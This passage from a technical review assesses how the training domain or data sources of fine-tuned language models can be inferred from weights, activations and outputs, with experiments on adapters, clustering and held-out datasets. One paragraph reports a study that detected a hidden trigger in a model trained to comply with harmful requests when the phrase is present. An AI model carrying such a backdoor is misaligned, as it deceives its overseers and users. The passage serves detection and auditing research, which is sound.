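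Putterman and colleagues found some evidence for this in image models. They trained 2,046 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion on different selections from ten classes of picture, then trained neural networks to predict facts about the data from each adapter's weights. A network given only singular values predicted the number of classes in an adapter's training data with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for the next best network. Singular values alone gave only 65.6% accuracy in predicting which classes were present, compared with 90.4% for the best network, which also had information about directions.

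Rane's weight features are norms, singular values and similar summaries, and include no directions. This plausibly explains why they did worse than activations and outputs at predicting the domain of models trained on unseen datasets.

### Predicting an adapter's data sources

*Learning on LoRAs* was the first extensive study of neural networks that take adapters as input. Its language-model experiment used 2,000 adapters for Qwen2-1.5B, trained on data from ARC, a collection of science questions from many sources. For each adapter, Putterman and colleagues randomly chose which of 19 sources to include, along with the initialisation and training settings. The network's task was to predict, for each source, whether the adapter was trained on it.

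They compared five ways of presenting an adapter to the network. They also had the networks predict each adapter's validation loss, a measure of how well it had learned its task. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in that loss that the predictions account for.

| What the network receives | Accuracy on data sources | R² on validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| B and A, flattened | 51.6% | .113 |
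| B and A, rotated to match a template | 55.0% | .821 |
| Singular values only | 55.1% | .999 |
| The full product BA, flattened | 62.5% | .987 |
| Compressed products of B and A (GL-net) | 60.5% | .998 |

The GL-net architecture is designed to handle the factor ambiguity. It multiplies B on the left and A on the right by learned matrices, which shrinks the long side of each to about 32, and then multiplies the results together. Any G between the factors cancels, as it does in BA, but the new product has only about a thousand entries.

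If each source had an even chance of being in the training data, guessing would score 50%. The network that received the raw factors barely beat that, and the best result was 62.5%. Validation loss could be predicted almost perfectly from the same adapters, so the weights contained plenty of information about how well training had gone, but much less that the networks could use to identify the training sources.

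These results do not show that weights contain little about the domain. All 19 sources supply science questions, so they probably differ far less than medicine and law do, and each adapter was trained on a mixture of them. The 90.4% result for images came from ten classes chosen to be dissimilar. Putterman and colleagues did not run the equivalent experiment on language models, with adapters trained on clearly separate domains.

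An auditor would also have to handle adapters of different ranks. Putterman and colleagues trained networks to predict facial attributes from rank-4 image adapters and tested them on adapters of ranks 1 to 32. GL-net and the network that used full products mostly kept their accuracy, except at rank 1. The network that used singular values generalised less well.

### Searching for adapters with W2T

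W2T keeps every component from the QR and SVD construction and turns each one (an input direction, an output direction and a singular value) into a vector. A small transformer combines these vectors within each adapted matrix, giving more weight to components with large singular values. A second transformer combines the results across matrices into one vector for the whole adapter.

Han and colleagues tested whether these vectors could find adapters trained for the same task. They trained 1,296 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on four datasets: ARC-Challenge (the harder questions in ARC), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (mathematics) and MBPP (Python programming). They then trained 600 more adapters on samples of 1 to 256 examples and used each as a query to search the collection. A result counted as relevant if it was trained on the same dataset as the query.

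The score, NDCG@10, covers only the top ten results. A relevant result in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so higher positions count for more, and the score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. With four groups of nearly equal size, a random ordering would score about 25.

| Method | Average | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw weights | 35.7 | 39.9 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 24.4 |
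| GL-net | 44.0 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 81.4 |
| W2T | 65.7 | 99.1 | 50.8 | 25.0 | 88.0 |

W2T has the best average by a wide margin, but on GSM8K it does no better than a random ordering and worse than the raw cosine. Han and colleagues attribute this to how they trained the network. They trained both GL-net and W2T only to predict the accuracy of adapters trained on ARC-Easy, not to recognise tasks, and then reused the resulting vectors for the search. Training on ARC-Easy adapters may also have helped with ARC-Challenge, which comes from the same collection of questions.

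GL-net's score of zero on BoolQ is stranger, since a random ordering would have found some relevant adapters. The network must have consistently placed BoolQ queries closer to adapters for other tasks. This may be because the query adapters were trained on small samples with fixed settings, while those in the collection were trained on full datasets with varied settings. A network trained to predict accuracy might group adapters by how thoroughly they were trained, and so match a lightly trained BoolQ adapter with lightly trained adapters for other tasks.

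W2T's score also rises with the number of examples the query adapter was trained on, from 42.8 with one to 60.9 with eight and 72.0 with 256. The score for 64 examples is 65.71, identical to the headline average, so the main comparison probably uses only those queries. Even the one-example score is well above chance. But each task has only one dataset, so the test can't show whether W2T recognises mathematics in general or only GSM8K. The test also lacks a useful baseline, the cosine between the products BA, which would show how much of the gain over raw weights comes from removing the ambiguity and how much from the trained network.

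Another experiment tested whether labels closer to the content of the training text could be predicted from the weights. Han and colleagues trained 20,000 adapters on one short text each, labelled with any of 28 emotions, and tried to predict those labels. W2T's macro-F1, which balances missed labels against false ones and averages over the emotions, was only 5.7%. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks an adapter with a given emotion above one without it, was 61.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The other networks had AUROCs between about 48% and 52%.

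This is a poor result, but the adapters had very little training data. Each was trained on a single text for between one and four passes, in some cases at a very low learning rate, so the updates must have been tiny. Adapters for image models, trained for at least 100 steps, gave better results. The AUROC was 73.7% for bird attributes, with one training picture per adapter, and 89.6% for face attributes, with 21 pictures per adapter. A typical medical or legal fine-tune has thousands of training examples and should leave a much clearer trace than one sentence.

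The experiment on faces also shows how much the factor ambiguity matters. GL-net handles the ambiguity differently from W2T but scored almost the same, at 89.5%. The networks that received raw factors scored between 49% and 61%. When Han and colleagues removed the QR and SVD step from W2T and gave it the flattened factors instead, its performance fell close to that level.

W2T assumes standalone adapters that share a base model and change the same set of matrices, though it can still work after a small change of base. Han and colleagues trained it on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5. Its AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 89.3% when it was trained on adapters for version 1.5. They did not test a change of base with language models, and all their language adapters changed the query and value matrices in the attention blocks, at rank 8. Adapters on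 public hubs vary more, so an auditor might have to train a separate reader for each common configuration or find a way to convert between them.

### Singular vectors as learned behaviours

A fully fine-tuned model has no B and A, so the factor ambiguity doesn't arise. Full weights have other ambiguities, since reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, a 2025 workshop paper, treats all such equivalent sets of weights as one object and finds that they still contain information about the fine-tuning data. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the base model's neuron order, so subtracting the base weights usually works, although a developer could prevent this by shuffling the neurons before uploading the model.

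Zhong and Raghunathan use the SVD of ΔW without training a network to interpret it. They argue that the directions with the largest singular values correspond to the main behaviours a model acquired in fine-tuning. From each layer they take the last matrix in the attention block and the last matrix in the feed-forward block, because their outputs go directly into the activations that pass from layer to layer. They keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix, or 40 per layer and 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

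To see whether a text involves one of these behaviours, they run the fine-tuned model on it and compute the cosine similarity between each token's activation a and the direction u:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (|a| |u|)

A cosine far from zero, whether positive or negative, means the activation lies largely along a direction that fine-tuning changed. The method records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction on ordinary conversations, then flags any new input whose cosine falls outside that range.

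After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it raises a false alarm by doing either is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, about 256,000 ordinary inputs would guarantee a false alarm rate below 1%.

The directions seem to correspond to specific behaviours. Zhong and Raghunathan studied a model that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. A single direction in its fourth layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. That direction ranked twelfth by singular value in its matrix, so examining only the top few directions would have missed it.

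Models trained to forget a subject provide a closer test of whether weights reveal a domain. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method flagged 86% of prompts about the books and wrongly flagged 1.8% of ordinary conversations. For a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, it flagged only 34% of the relevant prompts. A direction in the weights can therefore track a subject, though not reliably, and neither model was trained to specialise in one.

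To identify a domain, an auditor can run the model on a large and varied set of conversations, pick out those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction, and read them to see what they have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan also used this approach to audit published chat models. Relying on alarms might miss a medical domain, because ordinary conversations include plenty of medical questions, which would give a medical direction a wide normal range.

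Naming a behaviour in this way requires running the model on suitable text. The directions come from the weights alone, but each is a list of 4,096 numbers with no obvious meaning until some text activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they can only find behaviours that occur in the conversations they use. If a model specialises in tax law and none of the conversations mention tax, the extreme examples will suggest a different specialism.

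A high cosine also doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the activation to point that way, because the base model may already use the same direction. An auditor could check by running the base model on the same text. They could also compare the activations entering the matrix with the input directions, since v·x measures how strongly an input triggers the change. Zhong and Raghunathan tried working without a base model by applying the SVD to the fine-tuned weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, which is a good reason to use the weight difference when the base model is available.

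### Profiles of the weights

Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) propose much simpler fingerprints in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*. Each layer of their models has seven types of weight matrix, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. To build one fingerprint, the standard-deviation vector, they pool the weights of each type across layers, compute the standard deviation for each type, and normalise the seven results.

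To build the clustering vector, they take the largest singular values of every matrix (16 in their main example) and use the k-means algorithm to sort the matrices into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. They then average the labels for each type of matrix. For example, if all the query matrices fall into group 1, the entry for that type is 1.

One claim is that after LoRA training, the standard-deviation vector of the update BA depends on the dataset and not on the base model, while the reverse holds for the clustering vector. If this were true, an auditor could compare adapters made for different base models, which is difficult with activations, and could use the clustering vector to check which base model an adapter belongs to.

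The evidence is thin. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, separately on a dataset of general instructions and a dataset of reasoning problems, for one epoch each. They plotted the vectors as curves and judged by eye that the standard-deviation curves for the same dataset nearly coincided. They report no statistical tests. They also report no repeated runs with different seeds, so it's unclear how much a curve would vary between two runs on the same data.

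The two datasets differ in size as well as content. The instruction dataset has about 52,000 examples and the reasoning dataset about a thousand, so one epoch on the instruction dataset takes roughly fifty times as many training steps. The curves might therefore reflect the amount of training. Neither dataset represents a domain like medicine or law.

The standard-deviation vector may also fail to identify a domain for a more basic reason. When the entries of a matrix average about zero, their standard deviation is the matrix's overall magnitude divided by the square root of the number of entries, so the vector records only how much each type of matrix changed, not the direction of the change. Two domains that changed the same types of matrix by similar amounts would look alike.

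The clustering vectors have a different weakness, which is that the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary. A second run of k-means could swap them and turn every entry x into 1 − x, so the labels have to be matched before comparing vectors. Even then, with two groups and seven types of matrix, unrelated models could easily agree by chance. A convincing test of either claim would need several datasets per domain, several seeds per dataset and more than two base models.

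## Clustering fine-tuned models by domain

To group models, an auditor first needs a measure of the distance between their vectors. The choice of measure matters when models in the same domain have changed by different amounts. Suppose two medical models have the vectors (1, 0) and (4, 0), and a legal model has (0, 1). The straight-line distance from the first medical model is 3 to the second but only 1.41 to the legal model. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, ignores length, so it is 0 between the two medical models and 1 between either of them and the legal model.

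Xu and colleagues use cosine similarity to find a model's nearest neighbours. Their project page has an interactive map of 66 models, where a user picks a model and sees all the others within a chosen distance. Finding neighbours is often enough for an auditor with one unidentified model, but sorting a whole collection also requires a clustering algorithm.

K-means, the most common clustering method, starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It uses straight-line distance, so an auditor who prefers cosine similarity should first rescale every vector to length 1. Hierarchical clustering starts with each model in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Under one common rule, complete linkage, the distance between two groups is the largest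 distance between a member of one and a member of the other.

### How many groups?

Neither algorithm determines the number of groups. A common solution is to try several numbers and keep the one with the highest silhouette score. *HyperCT* (2026) does this for LoRA adapters that analyse chest scans, using flattened weights, cosine distance and complete linkage. Four groups gave the highest score (.30) in a range of two to eight. The groups made medical sense, with one, for example, containing tasks about airway disease and scarring.

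The highest score doesn't always determine how many groups to use. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) clusters 22 tasks by which parts of a model they rely on. The score peaked sharply at two groups, with a broader, lower peak around five. The paper reports five because that was the largest number of groups that stayed stable across all nine models tested. An auditor might likewise find that a collection of fine-tuned models divides most clearly into code and everything else, and that medicine and law only separate when the algorithm looks for more groups.

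Some number of groups will score highest even when the data have no real groups. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) applied the procedure to text embeddings of 50,000 reasoning problems and got scores of about .05 for every number of groups from two to six, far below .25, the usual threshold for even weak structure. The silhouette score also requires at least two groups, so the procedure can never return a single group.

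### Why a t-SNE picture is weak evidence

Papers often illustrate clusters with t-SNE, an algorithm that places high-dimensional vectors on a two-dimensional plot. It is designed to keep each vector's near neighbours close, and it adjusts the scale around each vector so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This adjustment can magnify small differences in distance.

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE can recover clusters that are already well separated. But clear clusters in a t-SNE map don't prove that the original vectors were well separated. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which the map shows two clusters although the original distances are nearly uniform. In another example, all the data except one adversarially placed point divide easily into two clusters, but the map shows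 no distinct clusters.

Xu and colleagues' maps show tidy domain clusters for Delta Activations, but their silhouette scores are better evidence. Colours on a map can draw attention to the wrong grouping. In Rane's map of activation features, the tight pairs are models trained on the same dataset, while the medical and narrative models are mixed together.

### Known labels and found groups

Xu and colleagues used the known domains as the groups, so even a high silhouette score doesn't show that an algorithm could find the domains unaided. In *HyperCT*, an algorithm formed the groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups that gave the highest score. Its score of .30 therefore isn't comparable with Xu and colleagues' scores.

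*Evaluating Embedding Generalization* (2025), a study of how models represent number sequences, calculates the silhouette score once with the true labels and once with labels from k-means. If only the k-means score is high for a set of fine-tuned models, their vectors form groups, but the groups may reflect something other than domain, such as training settings or data format.

A more direct test is to compare the groups an algorithm finds with the true domains. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs of models. As *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) explains, it is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for a random clustering. The formula is

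ARI = (S − E) / (½(T + F) − E)

where T is the number of pairs that share a true domain, F the number that share a found group, and S the number that share both. E is the value of S expected by chance, which is T × F divided by the total number of pairs.

For example, a pool might contain 15 models, three in each of five domains. An algorithm might group the mathematics and commonsense models correctly, but put all the medical and legal models in one cluster and split the code models into a pair and a single model. Of the 105 pairs of models, 15 share a domain (T), 22 share a cluster (F) and 13 share both (S). The number expected to share both by chance (E) is about 3.1, so the adjusted Rand index is about .64.

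Xu and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. Their main silhouette score is high enough that k-means would probably recover most of the domains if given the right number of groups. It's less clear that k-means would do so in the harder tests below, or that an auditor would choose the right number.

### Delta Activations compared with other vectors

Xu and colleagues compared Delta Activations with several alternatives on the three pools of 15 models described earlier.

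| Vector | How it is built | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened adapter weights | The entries of B and A in one list of about 20 million numbers | −.043 |
| Compressed adapter weights | The same list, reduced to 14 numbers by principal component analysis | −.005 |
| Salient-parameter mask | A list marking which parameters matter most, without their values | .190 |
| Output sentence embeddings | Generated answers, converted to 384 numbers by a sentence encoder | .087 |
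| Delta Activations | Average shift in the last token's final-layer activation | .614 |

Delta Activations score .645 for Llama, .545 for Gemma and .653 for Qwen. Output embeddings are much less consistent, with scores of .221, −.053 and .096. Flattened weights score slightly below zero for all three.

A slightly negative score is roughly what vectors unrelated to the domain would produce. If the distances differ only by chance, the nearest of the four other groups will usually be a little closer to a model than its own group is.

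Compression could not have helped much. Fifteen vectors can differ in at most 14 independent directions, so reducing each to 14 numbers can preserve all the straight-line distances between them. The weights probably do badly because of the factor ambiguity described in the previous section. *HyperCT* may have avoided this because a single network generates all its adapters, which would tend to keep their factors comparable.

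Delta Activations don't depend on the use of LoRA. When Xu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with full fine-tuning, the score was .63.

### Different training settings

The models in the main pools share the same training settings, which makes the domains easier to separate. Xu and colleagues therefore trained new pools in which the three models for each domain differed in one setting.

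| What differed within each domain | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the data split | .65 | .55 | .65 | .61 |
| Number of examples (100, 1,000 or 10,000) | .66 | .51 | .68 | .62 |
| Number of epochs (1, 2 or 3) | .62 | .59 | .51 | .57 |
| Learning rate | .53 | .37 | .23 | .38 |

Changing the amount of data made almost no difference on average, even though 100 examples give about 40 training steps and 10,000 give nearly 4,000, with the standard batch size and three epochs. The effect of varying the number of epochs is small enough to be noise.

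The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, matters much more. Xu and colleagues give 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.0004 as an example of the three rates, a 40-fold range. On their project page, they claim scores above .58 under all variations, but the rates listed there range only from 0.00005 to 0.0002.

The length of the vectors may explain this. A model trained at a very low learning rate may barely move from its base, so in straight-line distance it could lie closer to other barely trained models than to the rest of its own domain, like the shorter medical vector in the example above. But a model trained for 40 steps should also move less than one trained for 4,000, yet differences in the amount of data did no harm. Very different learning rates may also change the direction of the shift. Calculating the scores with both kinds of distance would help distinguish these explanations.

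Models on public hubs differ in many settings at once. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 user-contributed adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they varied in rank and in which parts of the model they modified. Xu and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so even .38 may be optimistic for a collection like this.

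### Instruction styles and preference training

Each dataset in the main pools has a fairly uniform answer format, such as multiple choice. To test whether the clusters depended on this uniformity, Xu and colleagues trained three models on each of five parts of Tulu v2, a large collection of instruction data. The parts were step-by-step reasoning, instructions answered by GPT-4, user-shared conversations, coding instructions, and science.

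Delta Activations averaged .41 on these models (.33 for Llama, .41 for Gemma and .48 for Qwen). Output sentence embeddings averaged .08, and only Gemma's were much above zero, at .23. Delta Activations therefore work without a fixed answer format, although the separation is weaker.

This result is mixed for an auditor because only two of the five parts have a definite subject. A cluster in an unlabelled collection could therefore reflect a way of answering rather than a domain. The auditor might be able to tell which by inspecting the outputs of a few models in the cluster.

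The highest silhouette score, .93, comes from preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using UltraFeedback, HumanLLM and MetaMath-DPO. They trained three models on each dataset, using separate splits of 3,000 examples.

This doesn't show that preference optimisation leaves clearer traces of a domain than ordinary fine-tuning. With three groups, each model has only two others it could lie close to, instead of four. The datasets differ in purpose as well as subject. MetaMath-DPO is about mathematics, while HumanLLM is meant to make answers sound more human. A fair comparison would use the same base model and the same domains for both kinds of training.

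### Different base models

Delta Activations are most useful if models with different bases can be clustered together. Xu and colleagues tested this on ten models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two for each of the five domains. They subtracted the activations of each model's own base before comparing the vectors. All five domains formed clusters, with a silhouette score of .39.

Such a comparison can be meaningless even when the vectors have equal length, because models trained independently can arrange the same information differently. The 17th number in one model's activation may have no relation to the 17th in another's. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, so their activations are probably arranged in similar ways. The result therefore gives little reason to expect Delta Activations to work between, say, Llama and Qwen.

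Delta Meaning avoids this problem because it doesn't use activations. It scores .32 across the 8B and 1B Llama models and recovers four of the five domains. This is higher than its average of .20 on the main pools, where the task should be easier because the models share a base. However, the cross-base test used only ten models, and the score could have been quite different with another set.

### Finding a group from 20 examples

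Clusters are of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know what any of the models in them were trained on. Xu and colleagues' experiment with "task embeddings" suggests that the auditor could fine-tune a model on known data instead of searching each cluster for a documented one.

For each domain, the researchers fine-tuned the base model for five epochs on 20 examples they had not used before. They then computed the resulting model's Delta Activations and found the nearest model in the main pool by cosine similarity. The search succeeded if that model came from the same domain as the 20 examples.

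The procedure succeeded for all five domains with Gemma and for four out of five with both Llama and Qwen, a total of 13 out of 15, compared with about three expected from guessing. An auditor could use the same procedure to test a hunch, for example by training one small model on legal questions and another on medical ones, then seeing which is closer to the unknown model.

The small models were trained with a learning rate of 0.0033, 33 times the rate for the main pools, but most still landed near the right group. This may be partly because cosine similarity ignores the length of the shift, and partly because finding one correct neighbour is easier than separating whole groups.

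The main weakness of the test is that the 20 examples came from the same datasets used to fine-tune the models they were meant to find. An auditor might suspect that a model specialises in medicine but wouldn't know which medical dataset to draw on. The procedure always returns a nearest neighbour, even if none of the models belongs to the right domain, so the auditor would need to decide how close a model must be to count as a match.

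### Choosing models to merge

Xu and colleagues also tested whether Delta Activations could help choose which adapters to merge. Their test uses a method from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, who trained adapters for the language model FLAN-T5-large on nearly 200 tasks. For each new task, LoraHub draws 20 adapters at random and combines them as

(w₁B₁ + … + w₂₀B₂₀)(w₁A₁ + … + w₂₀A₂₀)

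A search then adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on five examples of the task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, this raised average accuracy from 27.0% for the base model to 34.7%.

Xu and colleagues replaced the random draw on 26 of these tasks. They used the five examples to compute a vector for the task, as in the previous experiment, and looked for adapters with similar vectors.

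| Adapters merged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 at random | 34.3% |
| The most similar one and 19 at random | 36.3% |
| The 20 most similar | 30.3% |

The 2.0-point gain from including one similar adapter is encouraging but may be partly luck, because LoraHub's results vary a lot between runs. Huang and colleagues got an average of 41.2% by taking the best of three runs for each task, and they attribute most of the variation to which adapters are drawn.

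The drop to 30.3% is more surprising. Xu and colleagues suggest that similar adapters interfere with one another when merged. LoraHub's formula could allow a lot of interference, because multiplied out it has 400 terms, and only 20 of them pair a B with its own A. The other 380 combine halves of different adapters, which weren't trained to work together. But merging randomly drawn adapters produces the same mismatched pairs, so they don't by themselves explain why similar adapters do worse.

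A simpler explanation may be that the most similar adapters are redundant. Huang and colleagues report identical accuracy on all 27 tasks for two adapters trained on different questions from the same dataset, WIQA. If the 20 most similar adapters include many near-duplicates like these, the search has far fewer than 20 distinct adapters to combine. A random draw is more likely to include an adapter that adds something useful the others lack.

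Selecting relevant adapters doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues chose the 20 adapters with the lowest error on the five examples, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 35.4%. These adapters may have been more varied, since adapters can be useful for the same task without having similar vectors.

Merging similar adapters can also work well when the merged adapter only has to perform the tasks its parts were trained for. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) merges 40 adapters into five so that they fit on a phone or similar device. Grouping by task gave better results than grouping by language. The paper's own clustering method beat random groups by about 2.1% to 4.5%, while k-means did no better than random groups.

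The choice of adapters may matter less when they come from a real hub. Liu and colleagues tested their collection on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each. Choosing adapters by their accuracy on the task worked better than choosing at random, but the advantage almost disappeared once they added an adapter trained on the 100 examples. With that adapter in place, replacing the hub adapters with random numbers made little difference. Adapters they had trained themselves on other test tasks did help, but the benefit shrank as they removed the most relevant ones.

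When merging adapters, it therefore seems better to use similarity to find one or two relevant adapters and add others that differ from them, rather than take only the nearest neighbours, and to check the result against an adapter trained directly on the available examples. Xu and colleagues suggest using Delta Activations to pick a set of adapters that is as spread out as possible, but they did not test this.

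The 30.3% figure isn't evidence against using the vectors to identify domains. An arbitrary selection of 20 adapters should have scored about as well as a random draw, but the 20 nearest did clearly worse. This suggests that adapters with similar vectors had something in common, though not necessarily their domain.

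## Predicting the domain when the dataset is new

Xu and colleagues' main pools use one dataset per domain, such as PubMedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law, so their clusters may reflect the datasets rather than the domains. The training templates may add to the problem, since the one they list for medicine includes the phrase "a medical question based on a PubMed article" and the one for law includes the name LegalBench.

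None of the other pools shows whether datasets from the same domain resemble one another more than they resemble datasets from other domains. In the pool of medical sub-specialties, each of the four datasets is its own group, so the silhouette score shows only that the vectors tell the datasets apart. That pool also has no legal or mathematical models to compare with the medical ones. The coding pool groups models by programming language, and the pools for instruction styles and preference training again have one dataset per group.

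### Traces of the dataset itself

A trained model can reproduce features of its dataset that have little to do with the subject. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied large collections of web text that developers use to train base models. Two of these, C4 and FineWeb, cover the web in general and went through similar filtering. When two machine learning researchers tried to tell which of the two a passage came from, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small language model trained for the task was right about 87% of the time. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting lowered the model's accuracy to 72%, so formatting explained only part of the difference it detected.

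These traces also appear in text generated by models. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a different web collection, and had them generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original collections matched 89.2% of the generated passages to the right collection, almost the same as for the original text (89.8%).

Fine-tuning uses far less data, but it can also pass on a style. When Mansour and Heckel fine-tuned a Qwen model on answers written by GPT-4o, a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models' text fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. Two fine-tuning datasets with answers from the same AI model might therefore leave similar traces, even if they cover different subjects.

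An earlier study, *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models* (2023), compared the effects of dataset, task and domain. Gueta, Venezian and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, and clustered the weight differences by cosine similarity. With one cluster per dataset, 98% of the models were in the right cluster. They also grouped models from about 20 datasets into three clusters, one for each task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, sentiment analysis and topic classification. This grouping was 90% accurate.

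They then added a fourth group, datasets of Twitter posts, which was defined by domain instead of task. The clustering still separated the three tasks fairly well but grouped the Twitter models poorly. The Twitter group's F1 score, which penalises both missed members and false ones, was about 30 out of 100. The score fell from 87 to 61 for topic classification and from 83 to 71 for sentiment analysis, and stayed at 100 for the third task. Gueta and colleagues point out that a model trained to judge the sentiment of tweets belongs to two groups. A collection from a public hub would have the same overlap, since a model trained on multiple-choice medical questions could end up near other medical models or other multiple-choice ones.

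### Eighteen datasets in five domains

Rane avoided relying on one dataset per domain by using three or four.

| Domain | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Medicine | PubMedQA, MedMCQA, ChatDoctor-HealthCareMagic, MedQA-USMLE |
| Code | Python-code-instructions-18k, Evol-Instruct-Code-80k, SQL-create-context, Code-instructions-122k |
| Mathematics | MetaMathQA, MathInstruct, Orca-Math-200k |
| Non-English text | IITB English–Hindi, OPUS-100 German–English, the non-English part of Aya |
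| Narrative prose | WritingPrompts, TinyStories, Opus-WritingPrompts, Instruction-Poems |

The base model was Qwen3.5-0.8B. Rane trained two LoRA models on each dataset, 36 in all, with rank 16 and the same settings. All but one were trained on 1.5 million tokens, so the size of a dataset couldn't reveal its domain. The exception, a PubMedQA model, was trained on 2.0 million, but replacing it with one trained on 1.5 million didn't change the domain accuracies. The two models for each dataset were trained on the same sample of text, but in a different order and from different random starting values.

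Three sets of features describe each model:

- weights: 48 numbers that summarise the size of the LoRA updates and their singular values
- activations: 78 numbers that summarise the model's activations on 200 neutral prompts
- outputs: 455 numbers that describe its answers to the same prompts, of which 384 come from a sentence encoder and the rest cover length, common tokens and how uncertain the model was about each next token

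For each set, Rane trained a logistic regression classifier. It rescales every feature to the same average and spread. It then computes a weighted sum of the features for each domain, using weights learned from the labelled models, and predicts the domain with the highest sum.

Before training any models, Rane fixed the prompts, the assignment of datasets to domains, the training and test splits, and the scoring script. Rane then ran the script once on the 36 models. This prevents an experimenter from trying many versions of a test and reporting the best one. Rane did not fix the features in advance, but developed them on a separate split of the data.

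### The held-out-dataset test

The test measures whether a classifier can predict a model's domain when none of the classifier's training examples come from models fine-tuned on the same dataset, such as PubMedQA.

1. Remove both PubMedQA models from the collection.
2. Train the classifier on the other 34 models. Six of them are medical, two from each of the other three medical datasets.
3. Use the classifier to predict the domain of each PubMedQA model. Only "medicine" counts as correct.
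4. Put the PubMedQA models back, remove the two models for another dataset, and train a new classifier. Continue until every dataset has had its turn.

This produces 18 classifiers and 36 predictions for each set of features.

Both models fine-tuned on a dataset must be held out of the classifier's training data. In a pilot, Rane held out only one model per dataset, and the classifier got every domain right. A control with shuffled labels showed that it was recognising datasets rather than domains. This kind of control groups unrelated datasets, such as PubMedQA and TinyStories, under a made-up label. A classifier that still predicts the labels correctly must be remembering which dataset belongs to which label.

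| Features | Correct domain | 95% interval, resampling models | 95% interval, resampling datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 of 36 (42%) | 25–58% | 19–64% |
| Activations | 22 of 36 (61%) | 44–78% | 42–81% |
| Outputs | 23 of 36 (64%) | 50–78% | 42–86% |

Random guessing among five domains would be right 20% of the time. Predictions based on activations and those based on outputs were both right about three times as often, but more than a third of each were wrong.

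### How certain are the results?

The two columns of intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. For the first, Rane drew 36 predictions at random from the original 36, allowing repeats, calculated the accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies.

This treats the 36 predictions as independent, but the two models for each dataset learned from the same text, so a classifier that gets one right will usually get the other right too. For the second column, Rane instead drew 18 whole datasets at random, each with both of its predictions. These dataset-clustered intervals are wider and more reliable.

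The clustered intervals for activations and outputs both start at 42%, so predictions from either are clearly better than guessing. The interval for weights starts at 19.4%, just below chance, and Rane concludes that the weight result is not established.

The 20% figure for chance is also debatable. Removing a dataset always leaves its domain with fewer training examples, so a classifier that learned nothing and guessed each domain as often as it appeared in the training data would be right only about 16% of the time. The weights narrowly beat that figure, but a result that depends on choosing 16% over 20% is weak, and an auditor shouldn't rely on it.

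The ranking of the three kinds of evidence is also uncertain. Rane predicted that weights would be the most informative and outputs the least. Instead, outputs were the most informative and weights the least, but outputs gave the correct domain for only one more model than activations did, and all three clustered intervals overlap. The weight features also leave out singular directions, so better features might change the order.

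### Recognising a dataset is much easier

In a separate test, Rane trained classifiers to name the dataset instead of the domain, using one model from each dataset for training and the other for testing. Classifiers using weights or activations named the right dataset for all 36 models, and those using outputs did so for 34. Random guessing would get about two right. The same weight features that barely distinguished medicine from other domains could distinguish all 18 datasets.

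Rane relates this to *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025), which showed that models trained on identical data can still be distinguishable. When three models differed only in their random seed, a classifier attributed single passages to the right one 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But those differences come from the training run, and Rane's classifier has to ignore them to match two models trained on the same dataset. Mansour and Heckel's results are a closer parallel because they concern traces that come from the data.

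Rane trained a third model on a new sample from each dataset to test whether the scores were near-perfect because both models for a dataset had been trained on exactly the same examples. For 15 of the 18 datasets, the new sample was mostly different text. Across all 54 models, the weight classifier still made no mistakes and the other two classifiers made one each, so each classifier identified at least 17 of the 18 new models. The classifiers must therefore be picking up general characteristics of a dataset, such as its format, style and range of topics.

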